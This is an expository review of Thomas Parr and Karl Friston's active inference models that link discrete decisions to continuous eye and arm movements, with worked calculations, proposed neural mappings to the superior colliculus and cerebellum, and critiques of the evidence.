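# Thomas Parr and Karl Friston's hybrid models of decision and movement

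## Why a model of action needs both discrete choices and continuous movement

Thomas Parr and Karl Friston's hybrid models describe mathematically how a brain could turn a decision into a movement. They are based on active inference, the theory that perception and action both make sensations fit the predictions of an internal model. Friston is a neuroscientist at University College London. Parr did his PhD there with him and, according to UX Magazine's *Thomas Parr*, now works in neurology at Oxford.

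Suppose a person facing three lights decides to look at the left one. The decision has three possible answers, with nothing in between. Turning the eyes, however, is a continuous process. Several muscles around each eye have to change length by the right amounts, and the gaze passes through every angle between its start and its end. More generally, Parr and Friston (2018) write in *The Discrete and Continuous Brain* that animals can change the world only through continuous quantities such as muscle length or chemical concentration, yet deciding means selecting one course of action from several. Eye movements are a convenient test case because people make about four of these jumps (saccades) every second.

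Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) recount in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that early active inference models worked in continuous space and time, and that modellers later turned to discrete models because decision tasks usually present a series of separate alternatives. In *The graphical brain*, Friston, Parr and de Vries (2017) introduced the first general scheme for joining the two. They placed a discrete model of decisions on top of a continuous model of movement and used it to simulate a simple form of reading, in which the reader chooses where to look and then moves its eyes there.

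### Two ways to reduce a mismatch

A generative model is a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce sensory data. For the person facing the lights, the hidden causes include the positions of the lights and the direction of gaze. The data include light on the retina and proprioceptive signals from muscles and joints, which indicate the body's position. Perceiving means running the model in reverse, to infer the probable causes from the data.

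Exact reversal is usually too hard to compute. Active inference therefore has the brain hold an approximate belief, q(θ), about the hidden causes θ, and improve it step by step. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution, which the activity of a group of neurons might represent, and nothing that the person could put into words. The measure of success is variational free energy, F:

F = E_q[ln q(θ) − ln p(y, θ)] ≥ −ln p(y)

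Here p(y, θ) is the generative model, y is the sensory data, and E_q is the average over the belief q. The model evidence, p(y), is the probability of the data under the model. Free energy is never less than the negative logarithm of the evidence, and the gap between the two measures how far q is from the exact posterior, p(θ | y).

Perception and action are the two ways to reduce F, and Parr, Limanowski and colleagues (2021) write them as a pair of optimizations in *The computational neurology of movement under active inference*. Perception changes the belief to make the data more probable, without moving too far from what the brain believed before. Action changes the data to make them more probable under the current belief. If the model predicts a gaze ten degrees to the left while the eye muscles signal a gaze straight ahead, the person can either revise the prediction or turn the eyes.

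The effect of a mismatch depends on precision, which is inverse variance or, more loosely, confidence. Suppose a prior belief places a light at 10 degrees with a precision of 1, and visual data place it at 14 degrees with a precision of 3. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best combined estimate is the precision-weighted average, 13 degrees. If the precisions were swapped, the estimate would be 11 degrees.

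The free energy principle rules out very little by itself. Parr and colleagues acknowledge that, according to the complete class theorems, any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. We therefore learn almost nothing from the claim that a movement minimizes free energy until someone specifies the generative model. The hybrid models are interesting for the particular assumptions Parr and Friston built into them.

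### The discrete level

The discrete level has a finite set of hidden states, which are the places where the gaze could be, and a finite set of outcomes, which are the observations that each state can produce. Friston and colleagues specify the rest with four arrays of numbers. A gives the probability of each outcome in each state, and B gives the probability of moving from one state to another under a given action. C contains the preferences over outcomes, and D contains the beliefs about the starting state. A policy is a sequence of actions, so a person who will look twice, each time at one of three lights, has nine policies to consider.

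For each policy, the discrete level computes a belief about the state at every step, past and future. Each belief combines what the preceding state makes likely, what the following state implies, and any outcome the person has observed at that step. An observation at the first step can therefore change expectations about the last, as planning requires.

In these models, an agent infers which policy it is probably pursuing and acts on that inference, whereas in most theories of choice it computes values and then picks. Friston and colleagues call policies "fictive constructs" that action makes real. Da Costa and colleagues describe preferences as an optimism bias, because the model counts preferred sensations as more likely and so favours the courses of action that would bring them about. A person who wants to see the green light expects to see it, and the model has no separate measure of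 reward.

To compare policies the level has to score outcomes that have not happened yet. Free energy is a function of data, and the future has supplied none, so the level uses expected free energy, G, which averages over the outcomes that each policy predicts:

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + E_Q(s|π)[H[P(o|s)]]

The first term is risk. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it compares the outcomes o that policy π predicts with the preferred ones. The second term is ambiguity: the average uncertainty (entropy, H) about what the person would observe even if the state s were known. The level adds these up over future steps and converts the totals into probabilities:

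P(π) = softmax(−γG)

The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the resulting probabilities add up to one. A lower G gives a higher probability. The number γ is a precision, or confidence, that sets how strongly differences in G affect the probabilities. Parr and Friston associate it with dopamine.

For example, suppose there are two possible outcomes, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. There is only one future step and no ambiguity, so G consists only of risk. The predicted probabilities of the two outcomes are 0.9 and 0.1 under policy 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 under policy 2.

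G(1) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04

G(2) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.83

| | G | Probability at γ = 4 | Probability at γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Policy 2 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Both columns have the same preferences and predictions, and only the confidence differs. At low confidence, the choice is nearly random. Parr and colleagues later used the confidence parameter in a simulated arm to study movement disorders.

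With the same numbers, a third policy that was certain to produce the preferred outcome would score 0.22, which is worse than policy 1. This is because risk measures how well two distributions match. A preference of 0.8 means roughly that the outcome should occur four times in five, and certainty exceeds that. A modeller who wants an agent to pursue one outcome above all others has to give that outcome a preference close to 1.

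Ambiguity also changes the ranking. Suppose policy 1 leads with certainty to a single state, which produces the two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The predicted outcomes are the same as before, but the noise is now in the observation, and G rises from 0.04 to 0.36. The level therefore ranks policies higher when they lead to more informative observations. Friston and colleagues make the same point by rearranging G into two other parts, expected information gain and expected preference, an account in which exploration needs no separate bonus.

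### The continuous level

The continuous level has no list of alternatives. It tracks hidden states, x, such as the angle and angular velocity of the eye, and hidden causes, v, such as the location that draws the eye. One function, f, describes how the states change under the influence of the causes. A second, g, describes the sensations that result. Both come with random fluctuations:

dx/dt = f(x, v) + noise

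y = g(x, v) + noise

To represent movement as well as position, the continuous level uses generalized coordinates of motion, which are position, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives. Parr and Friston (2018), in *The Anatomy of Inference*, compare these to the coefficients of a Taylor series, the standard way to approximate a curve from its derivatives at one point. The continuous level thus represents a trajectory by its derivatives at a single moment, whereas the discrete level uses a sequence of states.

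Critics of feedback accounts of movement have argued that nerve signals arrive too late to steer by. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, reply that generalized coordinates can help compensate for the delay. Suppose a signal that is 20 milliseconds old shows the eye at 5 degrees, moving at 200 degrees per second and slowing by 2,000 degrees per second each second. A Taylor series estimates its current position as 5 + 4 − 0.4 = 8.6 degrees. This works only for short delays, because a Taylor series drifts from the true curve as the interval grows.

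Beliefs at this level change continuously. The estimated position moves at the estimated velocity, while prediction errors, each weighted by its precision, shift it toward the data.

### How a predicted sensation becomes a movement

The step from belief to movement depends on a deliberately false assumption in the generative model, whose continuous level treats the eye or hand as if something were pulling it toward an attracting point. In the 2021 arm model, this pull is an imaginary force that grows with the distance between hand and target. An arm under such a force would produce particular sensations at the shoulder and elbow, and the model predicts those sensations while the arm is still at rest.

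The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, or to the brainstem in the case of the eyes. There it meets signals from sensory fibres that carry the muscle's actual length and how fast that length is changing. The difference between the predicted and actual signals drives the motor neuron, and the muscle contracts, which brings the actual signal closer to the predicted one. When the two match, the net force is zero. Voluntary movement uses the same circuit as the knee-jerk reflex, but the mismatch comes from a change in the prediction rather than from a doctor's hammer changing the sensation.

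The brain could remove the error more easily by inferring that the arm is at rest, but then no movement would ever begin. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (2024) describes sensory attenuation as helping to start a movement. The brain briefly lowers its confidence in the body's current sensations, so that the prediction lasts long enough for the reflexes to fulfil it.

*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) distinguishes motor commands, which specify what a muscle should do, from proprioceptive predictions, which specify what the movement should feel like. The muscle activity that fulfils a prediction varies with the position of the limb. The rival theory, optimal control, needs an inverse model to calculate commands from goals and a forward model to predict the effects of those commands. Active inference keeps only the forward model and leaves reflexes to convert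 predictions into muscle activity. Adams and colleagues cite experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation to a monkey's motor cortex moved the arm to a particular place wherever it had started, as one would expect if the cortex specifies end results. They concede that such long stimulation is unnatural and may override the cortex's normal activity, so the experiments are suggestive at best.

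The idea resembles the older equilibrium point hypothesis, which Anatol Feldman introduced in the 1960s. He proposed that the brain sets a threshold length, λ, for each muscle. A muscle produces no active force until it is longer than its threshold, and then it pulls roughly in proportion to the excess, k(l − λ), where l is its length and k its stiffness. Lowering λ makes the muscle shorten until its pull balances the load, so the limb settles into a new posture without the brain having to calculate the forces. Parr and colleagues show in their 2025 review that the equations of active inference reduce to this scheme under certain assumptions, chiefly that predicted motion settles toward an attracting point and that sensory signals about the limb's position are precise. Adams and colleagues note that Feldman's threshold is not a prediction and that it determines only where the limb comes to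 rest, whereas active inference specifies velocity and acceleration along the way.

Because the hybrid models are related to the equilibrium point hypothesis, they are also open to criticisms of it. Mangalam and Stergiou (2026), in *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, grant that the hypothesis works for slow movements of a single joint. But they argue that it lacks a mechanism for working out the right thresholds for many muscles at once, which is needed to reach around obstacles on a table. Parr and Friston can partly answer this objection. Their arm model contains a function from joint angles to hand position, and the slope of that function converts a distance in space into changes at each joint. This handles the geometry, but a modeller would have to add obstacles and unfamiliar loads. Hipólito and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied skillful performance*, are also sceptical, although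 they work within active inference themselves. In their view, the switch from commands to predictions "only apparently" solves the hardest part of the inverse problem.

### What each level cannot do alone

Mangalam and Stergiou's question about what sets the equilibrium points shows why the continuous level needs a discrete one. The continuous level can execute movements. In Parr and Friston (2018), *Active inference and the anatomy of oculomotion*, a purely continuous model built on Newton's equations of motion produced both saccades and smooth pursuit, the slower movement with which the eyes follow a moving object. But such a model lowers the free energy only of the sensations arriving now. It has no policies, so it cannot compare what it would learn from the left light with what it would learn from the right. Friston and colleagues conclude that the hidden causes, the places that draw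 the eye, must come from a model that has policies.

The discrete level, by contrast, can compare sequences of looks several steps ahead and prefer the informative ones. But although its tables can record that the gaze will move from the middle light to the left one, they contain no forces, angles or speeds, and a muscle cannot act on a row of probabilities. Finer tables would make planning impractical. With 40 possible gaze angles and 50 one-millisecond steps, the planner would have to score about 10^80 sequences to choose among three lights, if any angle could follow any other. The hybrid model chooses from a short list of outcomes and gives each one an attracting point, so selecting one outcome is enough to start a whole movement.

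## The 2018 model of eye movements

In *The Discrete and Continuous Brain*, Parr and Friston placed a discrete level on top of their earlier Newtonian model of the eyes. In that model, muscles turn each eye against elastic and viscous forces, and the brain receives a visual signal and two proprioceptive signals, one for the eye's position and one for its velocity. The generative model is much simpler than the eyes, with a single gaze direction for both eyes and an attracting point instead of muscles. The eyes move together because both fulfil predictions from the same gaze direction.

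The discrete level chooses among three places to look (left, centre and right). A downward message turns that level's probabilities into a location for the attracting point, and an upward message turns the resulting movement back into probabilities.

### From probabilities to a location

The downward message begins with the policies. For each one, the discrete level predicts how likely the eye is to be looking at each target at the next step. It averages these predictions, giving more weight to the more probable policies, and arrives at one probability, o_m, for each target m. Every target also has a location, η_m, which the modeller sets by hand. The message is the average location:

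η = Σ o_m η_m

This is Bayesian model averaging, which weights the predictions of several hypotheses by their probabilities. The continuous level uses η as the mean of a bell-shaped prior over the attracting point, v. Reflexes move the eye toward that point.

Suppose the targets lie 10 degrees apart, at −1, 0 and 1 in units of 10 degrees, and the discrete level gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Their average position is then η = −0.1 + 0 + 0.7 = 0.6, so the prior draws the eye to a point 6 degrees right of centre, where there is no target. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, η is 0.97, which is very close to the right-hand target. But if they are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, η is 0, and the prior draws the eye to the central target even though its probability is zero.

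Parr and Friston (2019), in *The computational pharmacology of oculomotion*, suggested that this averaging might explain some drug effects. They simulated a task in which a participant keeps their eyes still, remembers where a target appeared, and looks there on a cue. They lowered the precision of the link between hidden states and outcomes, which they associate with the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. The predicted targets became less certain, the average location moved toward the centre, and the simulated saccades became slower and shorter. Hyoscine, a motion sickness drug that blocks acetylcholine, also slows and shortens people's saccades. The resemblance is encouraging but loose, because Parr and Friston did not fit the model to data and the drug acts in many parts of the brain.

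### From a movement back to probabilities

As the eye moves, the continuous level revises its belief about the attracting point. The discrete level must infer which target the revised belief supports. Parr and Friston treat each target as a rival hypothesis about the same sensations. The hypotheses share one model of the eye and differ only in their priors. Hypothesis m centres the prior on η_m, whereas the model that guided the movement centred it on the average, η.

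The obvious way to compare them would be to fit the continuous model again for each target. Bayesian model reduction makes this unnecessary. If we write out Bayes' rule for hypothesis m and for the averaged model and divide one by the other, the likelihood terms cancel, because both models predict the same sensations from the same attracting point. After rearranging and integrating over v, the log evidence for hypothesis m relative to the averaged model is

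L_m = ln ∫ q(v) [p(v | o_m) / p(v | o)] dv

Here q(v) is the belief already formed at the continuous level. The evidence for a target increases if its prior assigns more probability than the averaged prior to the places where the attracting point now seems to be.

For bell-shaped beliefs the integral has an exact solution, which Priorelli and Stoianov (2025), in *Deep Hybrid Models*, write out in terms of means and precisions. If every prior has the same precision, Π, and the fitted belief has mean μ and precision P, it becomes

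L_m = ½(Pμ_m² − Πη_m² − Pμ² + Πη²), where μ_m = μ + (Π/P)(η_m − η)

The quantity μ_m is the belief that the continuous level would have reached had it started from target m.

Suppose, in the same example, that the eye muscles signal a position of 1, and that the prior and the sensory signal both have a precision of 4. Because the precisions are equal, the posterior mean is 0.8, halfway between the prior mean of 0.6 and the sensed position of 1. The posterior precision is 8. This calculation is simplified because it treats the sensed position as direct evidence about the target. In the full model, sensations inform beliefs about the eye's position and velocity, which inform the belief about the attracting point.

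For the right-hand target, μ_m is 1 and L_m = ½(8 − 4 − 5.12 + 1.44) = 0.16. The same calculation gives −0.84 for the centre and −3.84 for the left. The discrete level adds each value to the logarithm of that target's prior probability and passes the totals through a softmax, which raises the probability of the right-hand target from 0.7 to about 0.903. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for an eye that stops at the averaged location and for one that never leaves the centre.

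| Target | Probability before | After, eye sensed at 1 | After, eye sensed at 0.6 | After, eye sensed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (−1) | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| Centre (0) | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.188 | 0.405 |
| Right (1) | 0.7 | 0.903 | 0.802 | 0.521 |

Even if the eye moves only as far as the averaged prior specifies, to 0.6, this strengthens the case for the right-hand target, because 0.6 is closer to that target than to the others. Movement therefore tends to confirm the decision that produced it. Moving the eye changes where it is looking, which is the outcome in question, so this is less circular than it may seem. If the movement fails, the upward message lowers confidence in the right-hand target to 0.521.

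The discrete level then treats the updated probabilities as an observation and combines them with its expectations about earlier and later steps. This observation is graded, whereas an ordinary discrete model receives a definite outcome, such as "looking right".

### Four decisions a second

The continuous level produces evidence at every moment, but the discrete level updates in steps. Parr and Friston connect the two by adding up the log evidence over one cycle of about 250 milliseconds. The figures in the worked example are totals for one cycle. Twice as much evidence of the same kind would raise the probability of the right-hand target to 0.963, and a cycle of zero length would leave it at 0.7.

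They take the length of the cycle from behaviour, using the rate of about four saccades a second. Researchers disagree about whether perception runs in regular cycles and, if so, how fast, though the theta and alpha rhythms of brain activity are the leading candidates. The saccade rate falls within the theta range, so a model of eye movements can adopt it without resolving that disagreement. In *The Anatomy of Inference*, Parr and Friston add a computational reason for having a cycle: the brain has to settle its beliefs about the present before it can use them to compare possible next actions.

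A fixed cycle is a strong simplification, since real fixations vary in length. It also breaks a saccade into pieces if the movement takes longer than one 250-millisecond step. This happened in the 2019 simulations when Parr and Friston raised the precision of the prior over eye position, which they associate with the inhibitory neurotransmitter GABA. The higher precision slowed the simulated saccades, as benzodiazepines, which strengthen the action of GABA, slow people's saccades.

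### What the simulation did

Parr and Friston describe their 2018 simulation as minimal. They gave the discrete level preferences for the sensations of looking at the centre, then left, then right, then back at the centre, as if an experimenter had told someone to look at the targets in that order. The model looked at them in that order, and Parr and Friston plotted its variables as though they were simultaneous recordings from neurons in several parts of the brain.

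In the simulated cortex, the firing of separate neurons represents the probabilities of left, centre and right at each of four time steps. When these neurons update, the expected free energy of each policy changes in the striatum. The striatum is the main input region of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. It inhibits the substantia nigra pars reticulata, an output region whose firing represents the probabilities of the policies. When a new policy such as "look right" becomes the most probable, the average location moves to the right, and the eye follows over about the next 100 milliseconds. A simulated neuron in the superior colliculus changes its firing smoothly with the eye's position, while the cortical neurons change in steps.

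The simulation shows that the two messages work together and can turn a list of preferences into a smooth sequence of eye movements. It is a weak test of planning, because the preferences already specified the sequence and looking provided no new information. The 2019 memory task was a harder test of the discrete level, which had to hold the location of a vanished target over several steps.

### Why the superior colliculus

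In the more ambitious part of the 2018 paper, Parr and Friston hypothesize that the two levels meet in the superior colliculus, a layered midbrain structure whose neurons form a map of visual space.

Parr and Friston's argument starts from the downward message. Computing the average location requires information about which target each policy would lead to and how probable each policy is. They attribute the first to the frontal eye fields, a region of cortex that helps to control gaze, and the second to the basal ganglia. The superior colliculus receives connections from both and sends connections to the parts of the brainstem that drive the eye muscles. The model thus offers a reason for these two inputs, which anatomists already knew about.

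Parr and Friston also match the model to the wiring of the cortex. In the model, the predicted outcomes must reach three places: one that scores the policies, one that averages the target locations, and one that compares the targets after the movement. Neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex connect to the striatum, the superior colliculus and the thalamus, and Parr and Friston assign one of these jobs to each. On this account, the colliculus handles only the downward message, and the upward message returns to the cortex through the thalamus.

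They also assign a variable to each of the three main types of neuron in the colliculus:

- Buildup cells lie all across the map. Each one stands for a possible target, and together they signal the error between the proposed target and the current estimate of the attracting point.
- Fixation cells lie at the end of the map that represents the centre of gaze, and fire while the eye is still. They hold the current estimate of the attracting point as a continuous quantity.
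- Burst cells fire at the start of a saccade. They signal the error between predicted and actual visual input.

The conversion from discrete to continuous takes place where buildup cells inhibit fixation cells. Parr and Friston suggest that this inhibition is stronger the farther apart the cells are. An active cell's position on the map would then determine the size of its effect, so a choice among separate cells could become a distance.

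### How well the anatomy holds up

Parr and Friston call these assignments speculative. They based them on known anatomy, so the model's fit with that anatomy is not independent evidence for the model. They also had some freedom in making the two fit. In *The Anatomy of Inference*, they assume that the cortex duplicates certain neurons in its deep layers. Without this assumption, the connections would not match, and they accept that other mappings are plausible.

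The physiological evidence comes mainly from Parr and Friston's earlier model of the brainstem. They visually compared simulated buildup cells with published single-neuron recordings and found a "remarkable similarity". In the recordings, a hill of activity appeared to travel across the colliculus during a saccade, from the place representing the target toward the place representing the centre of gaze. In the simulation, they drew a bump of fixed shape whose distance from the centre-of-gaze end equalled the model's error. The error shrinks as the eye approaches its target, so the bump has to travel in the right direction. The similarity shows that the recorded activity could represent this error, but many other models with a shrinking error would produce the same picture.

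The travelling hill itself may not be real. According to the 2025 review *Orienting Gaze Toward a Visual Target*, later experiments mostly failed to reproduce it, and most researchers abandoned the idea. Even before the 2018 model, *The Mechanism of Saccade Motor Pattern Generation*, a 2013 simulation study of the colliculus, noted that in primates the activity spreads too slowly to track the eye's error, and that in longer saccades it never reaches the end of the map. This is a serious problem for the role Parr and Friston give to buildup cells.

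The fixation cells are also in doubt. Another 2025 review, *Neurophysiology of Gaze Direction as Poly-Equilibrium*, argues that many observations count against a separate fixation zone in the colliculus, though some researchers still defend it. For example, neurons in the supposed zone fire bursts during miniature saccades, so they may represent very small movements instead of stillness.

Parr and Friston report a mismatch between their simulated burst cells and real ones. The simulated cells fire less than usual before a saccade in the opposite direction, whereas recordings show no clear drop. Parr and Friston suggest that separate groups of real neurons may carry positive and negative errors, or that cells with such a low resting rate have little room to fire less. In *Superior colliculus saccade motor bursts do not dictate movement kinematics*, Zhang, Malevich and colleagues (2022) found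 that the bursts differed in strength between upward and downward saccades even when the movements were alike. That agrees with Parr and Friston's view that burst cells do something other than command the speed of the eye. But Zhang and colleagues also found that bursts could be stronger when there was no visible target, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that they represent visual error.

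These problems affect the proposed cell types more than the choice of the colliculus. The colliculus has a map of intended eye movements and connects with the cortex, basal ganglia and brainstem, so it is a sensible place to turn a decision into a location, but many other theories of eye movement would also put that step there. This account differs from them in its use of Bayesian averaging and the specific roles it gives to cells, and the evidence for both is weak.

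### The tests they proposed

Parr and Friston say their account has face validity, meaning that it reproduces familiar observations, but they acknowledge that its predictive validity has yet to be established. They propose two experiments. In the first, researchers would fit the model to eye movements that people make during a brain scan, compute the neural activity the fitted model implies, and look for regions whose activity follows the same course. Each simulated signal should appear in the region the model assigns it to. In the second, researchers would record from single neurons in every relevant area during an eye movement task and compare every simulated signal with every recording. For example, the simulated signal for buildup cells should explain recordings from the colliculus better than those from the striatum.

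No published study seems to have carried out either experiment. The closest is *Dynamic Causal Modelling of Active Vision* (Parr, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which used magnetoencephalography to measure the magnetic fields of brain activity. Fourteen people looked at 16 black dots on a screen. Each dot turned red when they looked at it, and they tried not to look back at the red ones. The hypothesis was that the connections between the frontal eye fields and a region farther back on the right side of the brain would change as people learned what they would see in each place.

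Parr and colleagues compared 16 versions of a network model, each allowing a different combination of four connections to change between the first eight dots and the last eight. In the best version, which had a posterior probability of 0.827, the frontal regions inhibited the other region less as the trial went on. This supports one idea about how the cortex represents the results of looking. But the analysis averaged all the participants together, and did not include the colliculus or the exchange of messages between a discrete and a continuous level.

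The continuous level can be fitted to behaviour. Adams, Bauer and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic causal modelling of eye movements during pursuit*, fitted an active inference model to the eye movements of people following a target that periodically disappeared from view, and estimated the precision of the participants' beliefs about its motion. Their model concerned smooth pursuit, so it did not involve a choice among targets.

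Parr and Friston have since suggested easier tests. In the 2019 paper, they propose fitting the model to people's choices in the memory task and checking whether each person's estimated confidence in policies correlates with how often they blink, a rough sign of dopamine activity. They also predict that a drug that blocks noradrenaline should make performance more sensitive to a loss of dopamine. In the model, a confident plan can make up for a poor memory of the target, but a person who lacked both would perform poorly.

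Parr and Friston suggest that the motor thalamus and motor cortex together do for the limbs what the colliculus does for the eyes. Damage to the pathway into the motor thalamus should then make it hard to choose or begin a movement, while damage to the outputs of the motor cortex should distort the movement's path.

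## The 2021 model of arm movements and neurological signs

In 2021 Parr and Friston, with Jakub Limanowski and Vishal Rawji, extended the hybrid model from the eyes to an arm. They wanted to know whether damaging different parts of the model would produce the kinds of abnormal movement that neurologists see after damage to different parts of the nervous system. They simulated two tests from a neurological examination. In one, a clinician taps a tendon with a hammer and watches the reflex. In the other, the finger-nose test, a patient alternately touches their nose and the clinician's finger while the clinician keeps moving the finger.

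### One arm, two levels of planning

The continuous level tracks three joint angles (rotation of the shoulder, flexion of the shoulder and flexion of the elbow) and the velocity of each. The imaginary force that pulls the hand toward the attracting point changes those velocities:

rate of change of joint velocities = κ Jᵀ(v − Θ(x))

Here v is the location of the attracting point, Θ(x) is the location of the hand when the joints have angles x, and κ is a constant that reflects the arm's inertia. J is the slope of Θ, which is how far the hand moves for a small change in each joint angle. Multiplying by its transpose, Jᵀ, converts a pull on the hand into a turning force at each joint. The level then predicts signals about the joint angles and their rates of change, the sight of the hand, and the colours of three targets.

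A fast discrete level supplies the attracting points, which are the three targets at the corners of a triangle and points between them. Its three policies move the attracting point clockwise around the triangle, move it anticlockwise or keep it where it is. The target to touch is dark, and at this level the dark target never changes.

A slow discrete level covers the whole task. It has nine states for the hand, one for each combination of starting and finishing corner, including three in which the hand stays put. Three more states represent which target is dark, and here the dark target can change from one step to the next.

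Each step of the slow level sets up a whole run of the fast one. If the slow level expects the hand to travel from the lower right corner to the top, it gives the fast level a starting state, through the array D, and makes one direction of travel more plausible in advance, through a further array, E. The fast level combines this prior with its own assessment of each policy:

P(π) = softmax(ln E(π) − F(π) − γG(π))

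F measures how poorly a policy accounts for the observations so far. G is the policy's expected free energy, given a preference for the hand being at the dark target. When the run ends, the slow level uses the starting state and policy that the fast level inferred as evidence about the journey the hand has just made. It then plans the next journey from there.

Psychologists call the grouping of small movements into larger units "chunking". In the model, one state of the slow level represents a series of attracting points, so a plan at that level can be "top, then lower left" without specifying the steps on the way. Parr and colleagues cite recordings from the striatum in which neurons signal the start and end of each unit of behaviour, and signal less often as repeated actions merge into longer units. But they wrote the chunks into the model by hand, so the model does not explain how practice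 forms them.

In the healthy simulation the dark target changed three times, and each time the hand reached it without overshooting. During the first reach the shoulder flexed a little and then began to extend while the elbow was still bending, which kept the hand from rising above the target. Parr and colleagues conclude that the model "dissolves" the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein's problem of how the brain chooses among the countless ways of making the same movement. Their priors do pick out a single trajectory, but three joint angles leave little freedom once the hand's position in three dimensions is fixed, and a real arm has more joints to coordinate.

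### Sensory precision and brisk reflexes

Parr and colleagues then made four synthetic lesions, changing one parameter at a time. They compared the resulting movements with clinical descriptions and published traces, but did not fit the model to any patient's data.

| Parameter changed | Tendon tap | Reaching | Matching syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory precision (Π) too high | Fast, large jerk | Normal | Corticospinal |
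| Smoothness (λ) too high | Small jerk, then swinging | Overshoot and oscillation | Cerebellar |
| Confidence in policies (γ) too low | Not simulated | Late, slow and small movements | Parkinsonian |
| Link between discrete levels (A) too weak | Not simulated | Brief detour when the target changes | Executive (frontal lobe) |

To simulate the tap, Parr and colleagues briefly increased the signal from the nerve fibres that sense how fast the biceps is stretching. The model did not predict a stretch, so the reflex corrected the error. The elbow flexed slightly and returned to its starting position. When they raised Π, the same error had more influence on the motor neurons, and the jerk became faster and larger. Neurologists call such reflexes brisk and associate them with damage to the corticospinal tract, the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord. Parr and colleagues therefore propose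 that the tract normally reduces the gain of spinal reflexes.

Parr and colleagues looked for support in a disease that leaves the tract intact. In stiff-person syndrome, the immune system attacks an enzyme that makes the inhibitory neurotransmitter GABA, and patients have exaggerated reflexes. The enzyme is present in the part of the spinal cord where the tract would adjust the reflexes. The match is imperfect, because sounds and touches can also startle people with stiff-person syndrome, which does not happen after a stroke in the tract. Parr and colleagues suggest that an autoimmune disease can affect inhibition more widely than a stroke can.

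Followers of Feldman's equilibrium point hypothesis think the stiffness that often follows a stroke has another explanation, which Parr and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 review. In this explanation, the muscle's threshold length, beyond which it starts to pull, has fallen. Suppose a muscle has a threshold of 10, a stiffness of 1 and a length of 12, so it pulls with a force of 2. Either doubling the stiffness or lowering the threshold to 8 raises the force to 4. At a length of 9, though, the muscle with doubled stiffness does not pull at all, while the muscle with the lower threshold pulls with a force of 1. A single tap might not distinguish the two explanations, but stretching the muscle slowly from a short length should.

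Raising Π had no visible effect on reaching. Parr and colleagues point out that coordination is relatively well preserved in people with corticospinal damage, although such damage can impair grasping, which the task did not involve. But normal reaching without sensory attenuation is hard to reconcile with the idea that attenuation helps to start a movement. Perhaps the increase in Π was large enough to exaggerate a reflex but too small to prevent a reach.

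### The dispute over inverse models

Parr and colleagues also use brisk reflexes to argue against the inverse models of optimal control. If the cortex sends predictions for reflexes to fulfil, it has to regulate the gain of those reflexes, so losing the cortex's influence should exaggerate them. Optimal control, in which the cortex sends ready-made commands, gives no reason to expect this. The argument favours predictions only slightly, because a defender of inverse models could add that the cortex also inhibits reflexes.

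*The perceptual shaping of anticipatory actions* makes a more direct comparison by simulating the adjustments a body makes before an expected disturbance to its balance. One version of the controller learned corrective motor responses, as an inverse model would. The other learned to predict the sensations that precede the disturbance and used those predictions to drive the movement. Only the sensory version gave robust control that generalized. This shows that a controller can anticipate a disturbance without an inverse model, but it does not show that the brain does so.

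Supporters of inverse models also raise the problem of delayed nerve signals, especially in fast movements. Parr and colleagues reply that earlier simulations of the equilibrium point hypothesis worked well when their physical parameters were close to a real limb's. They also cite a numerical model of eye movements to show that generalized coordinates can project a delayed signal forward. An arm is heavier than an eye and its signals travel farther, so the eye model does not settle whether delays are a problem for fast reaching.

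### Smoothness and the cerebellum

Projecting a signal forward works only if the signal changes smoothly, and the model has a parameter for how smooth it expects random fluctuations to be. These fluctuations come from physical processes that are fast but not instantaneous, so a disturbance at one moment is correlated with the disturbance a moment later. Parr and colleagues split precision into two factors:

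Π̃ = Π ⊗ S(λ)

Π is the spatial part, which expresses how closely signals should match their predicted values. S(λ) is the temporal part, which distributes confidence among position, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives according to the smoothness, λ. This λ is unrelated to Feldman's threshold, which has the same symbol. The sign ⊗ means that each entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other.

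Suppose the correlation between fluctuations falls off over time in a bell-shaped curve, and the model includes only position, velocity and acceleration. Doubling the width of the curve multiplies the weight on velocity errors by 4 and the weight on acceleration errors by 16, but leaves the weight on position errors unchanged. Overestimating the smoothness of the fluctuations therefore puts too much weight on errors in velocity and acceleration.

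In the simulation, overestimating λ made the first jerk after a tendon tap smaller, but the arm kept swinging. The 2025 review attributes this to the negative correlation between position and acceleration in smooth fluctuations. A pendulum has the same property, because it accelerates back toward the centre most strongly when it is farthest out. Neurologists call the swinging reflex "pendular" and see it after damage to the cerebellum, though usually at the knee.

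When the same arm reached for the targets, the hand overshot each one and followed a wavering path between them. The attracting points were the same as in the healthy simulation, so the plan was intact but the arm carried it out badly. The arm had been steady at rest before the tap, so the wavering resembles intention tremor, a shaking that appears during purposeful movement and is typical of cerebellar disease. Parr and colleagues found the paths "strikingly similar" to those the neurologist Gordon Holmes published in 1939 from patients with cerebellar injuries. The same change to their earlier eye model made saccades overshoot, which also happens after cerebellar damage.

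The direction of the error also makes biological sense, because Purkinje cells inhibit the cerebellum's output nuclei. If that output represents smoothness, losing Purkinje cells should make the estimate of smoothness too high. However, the model cannot yet learn λ, and Parr and colleagues note that it would need to in order to account for the cerebellum's role in learning.

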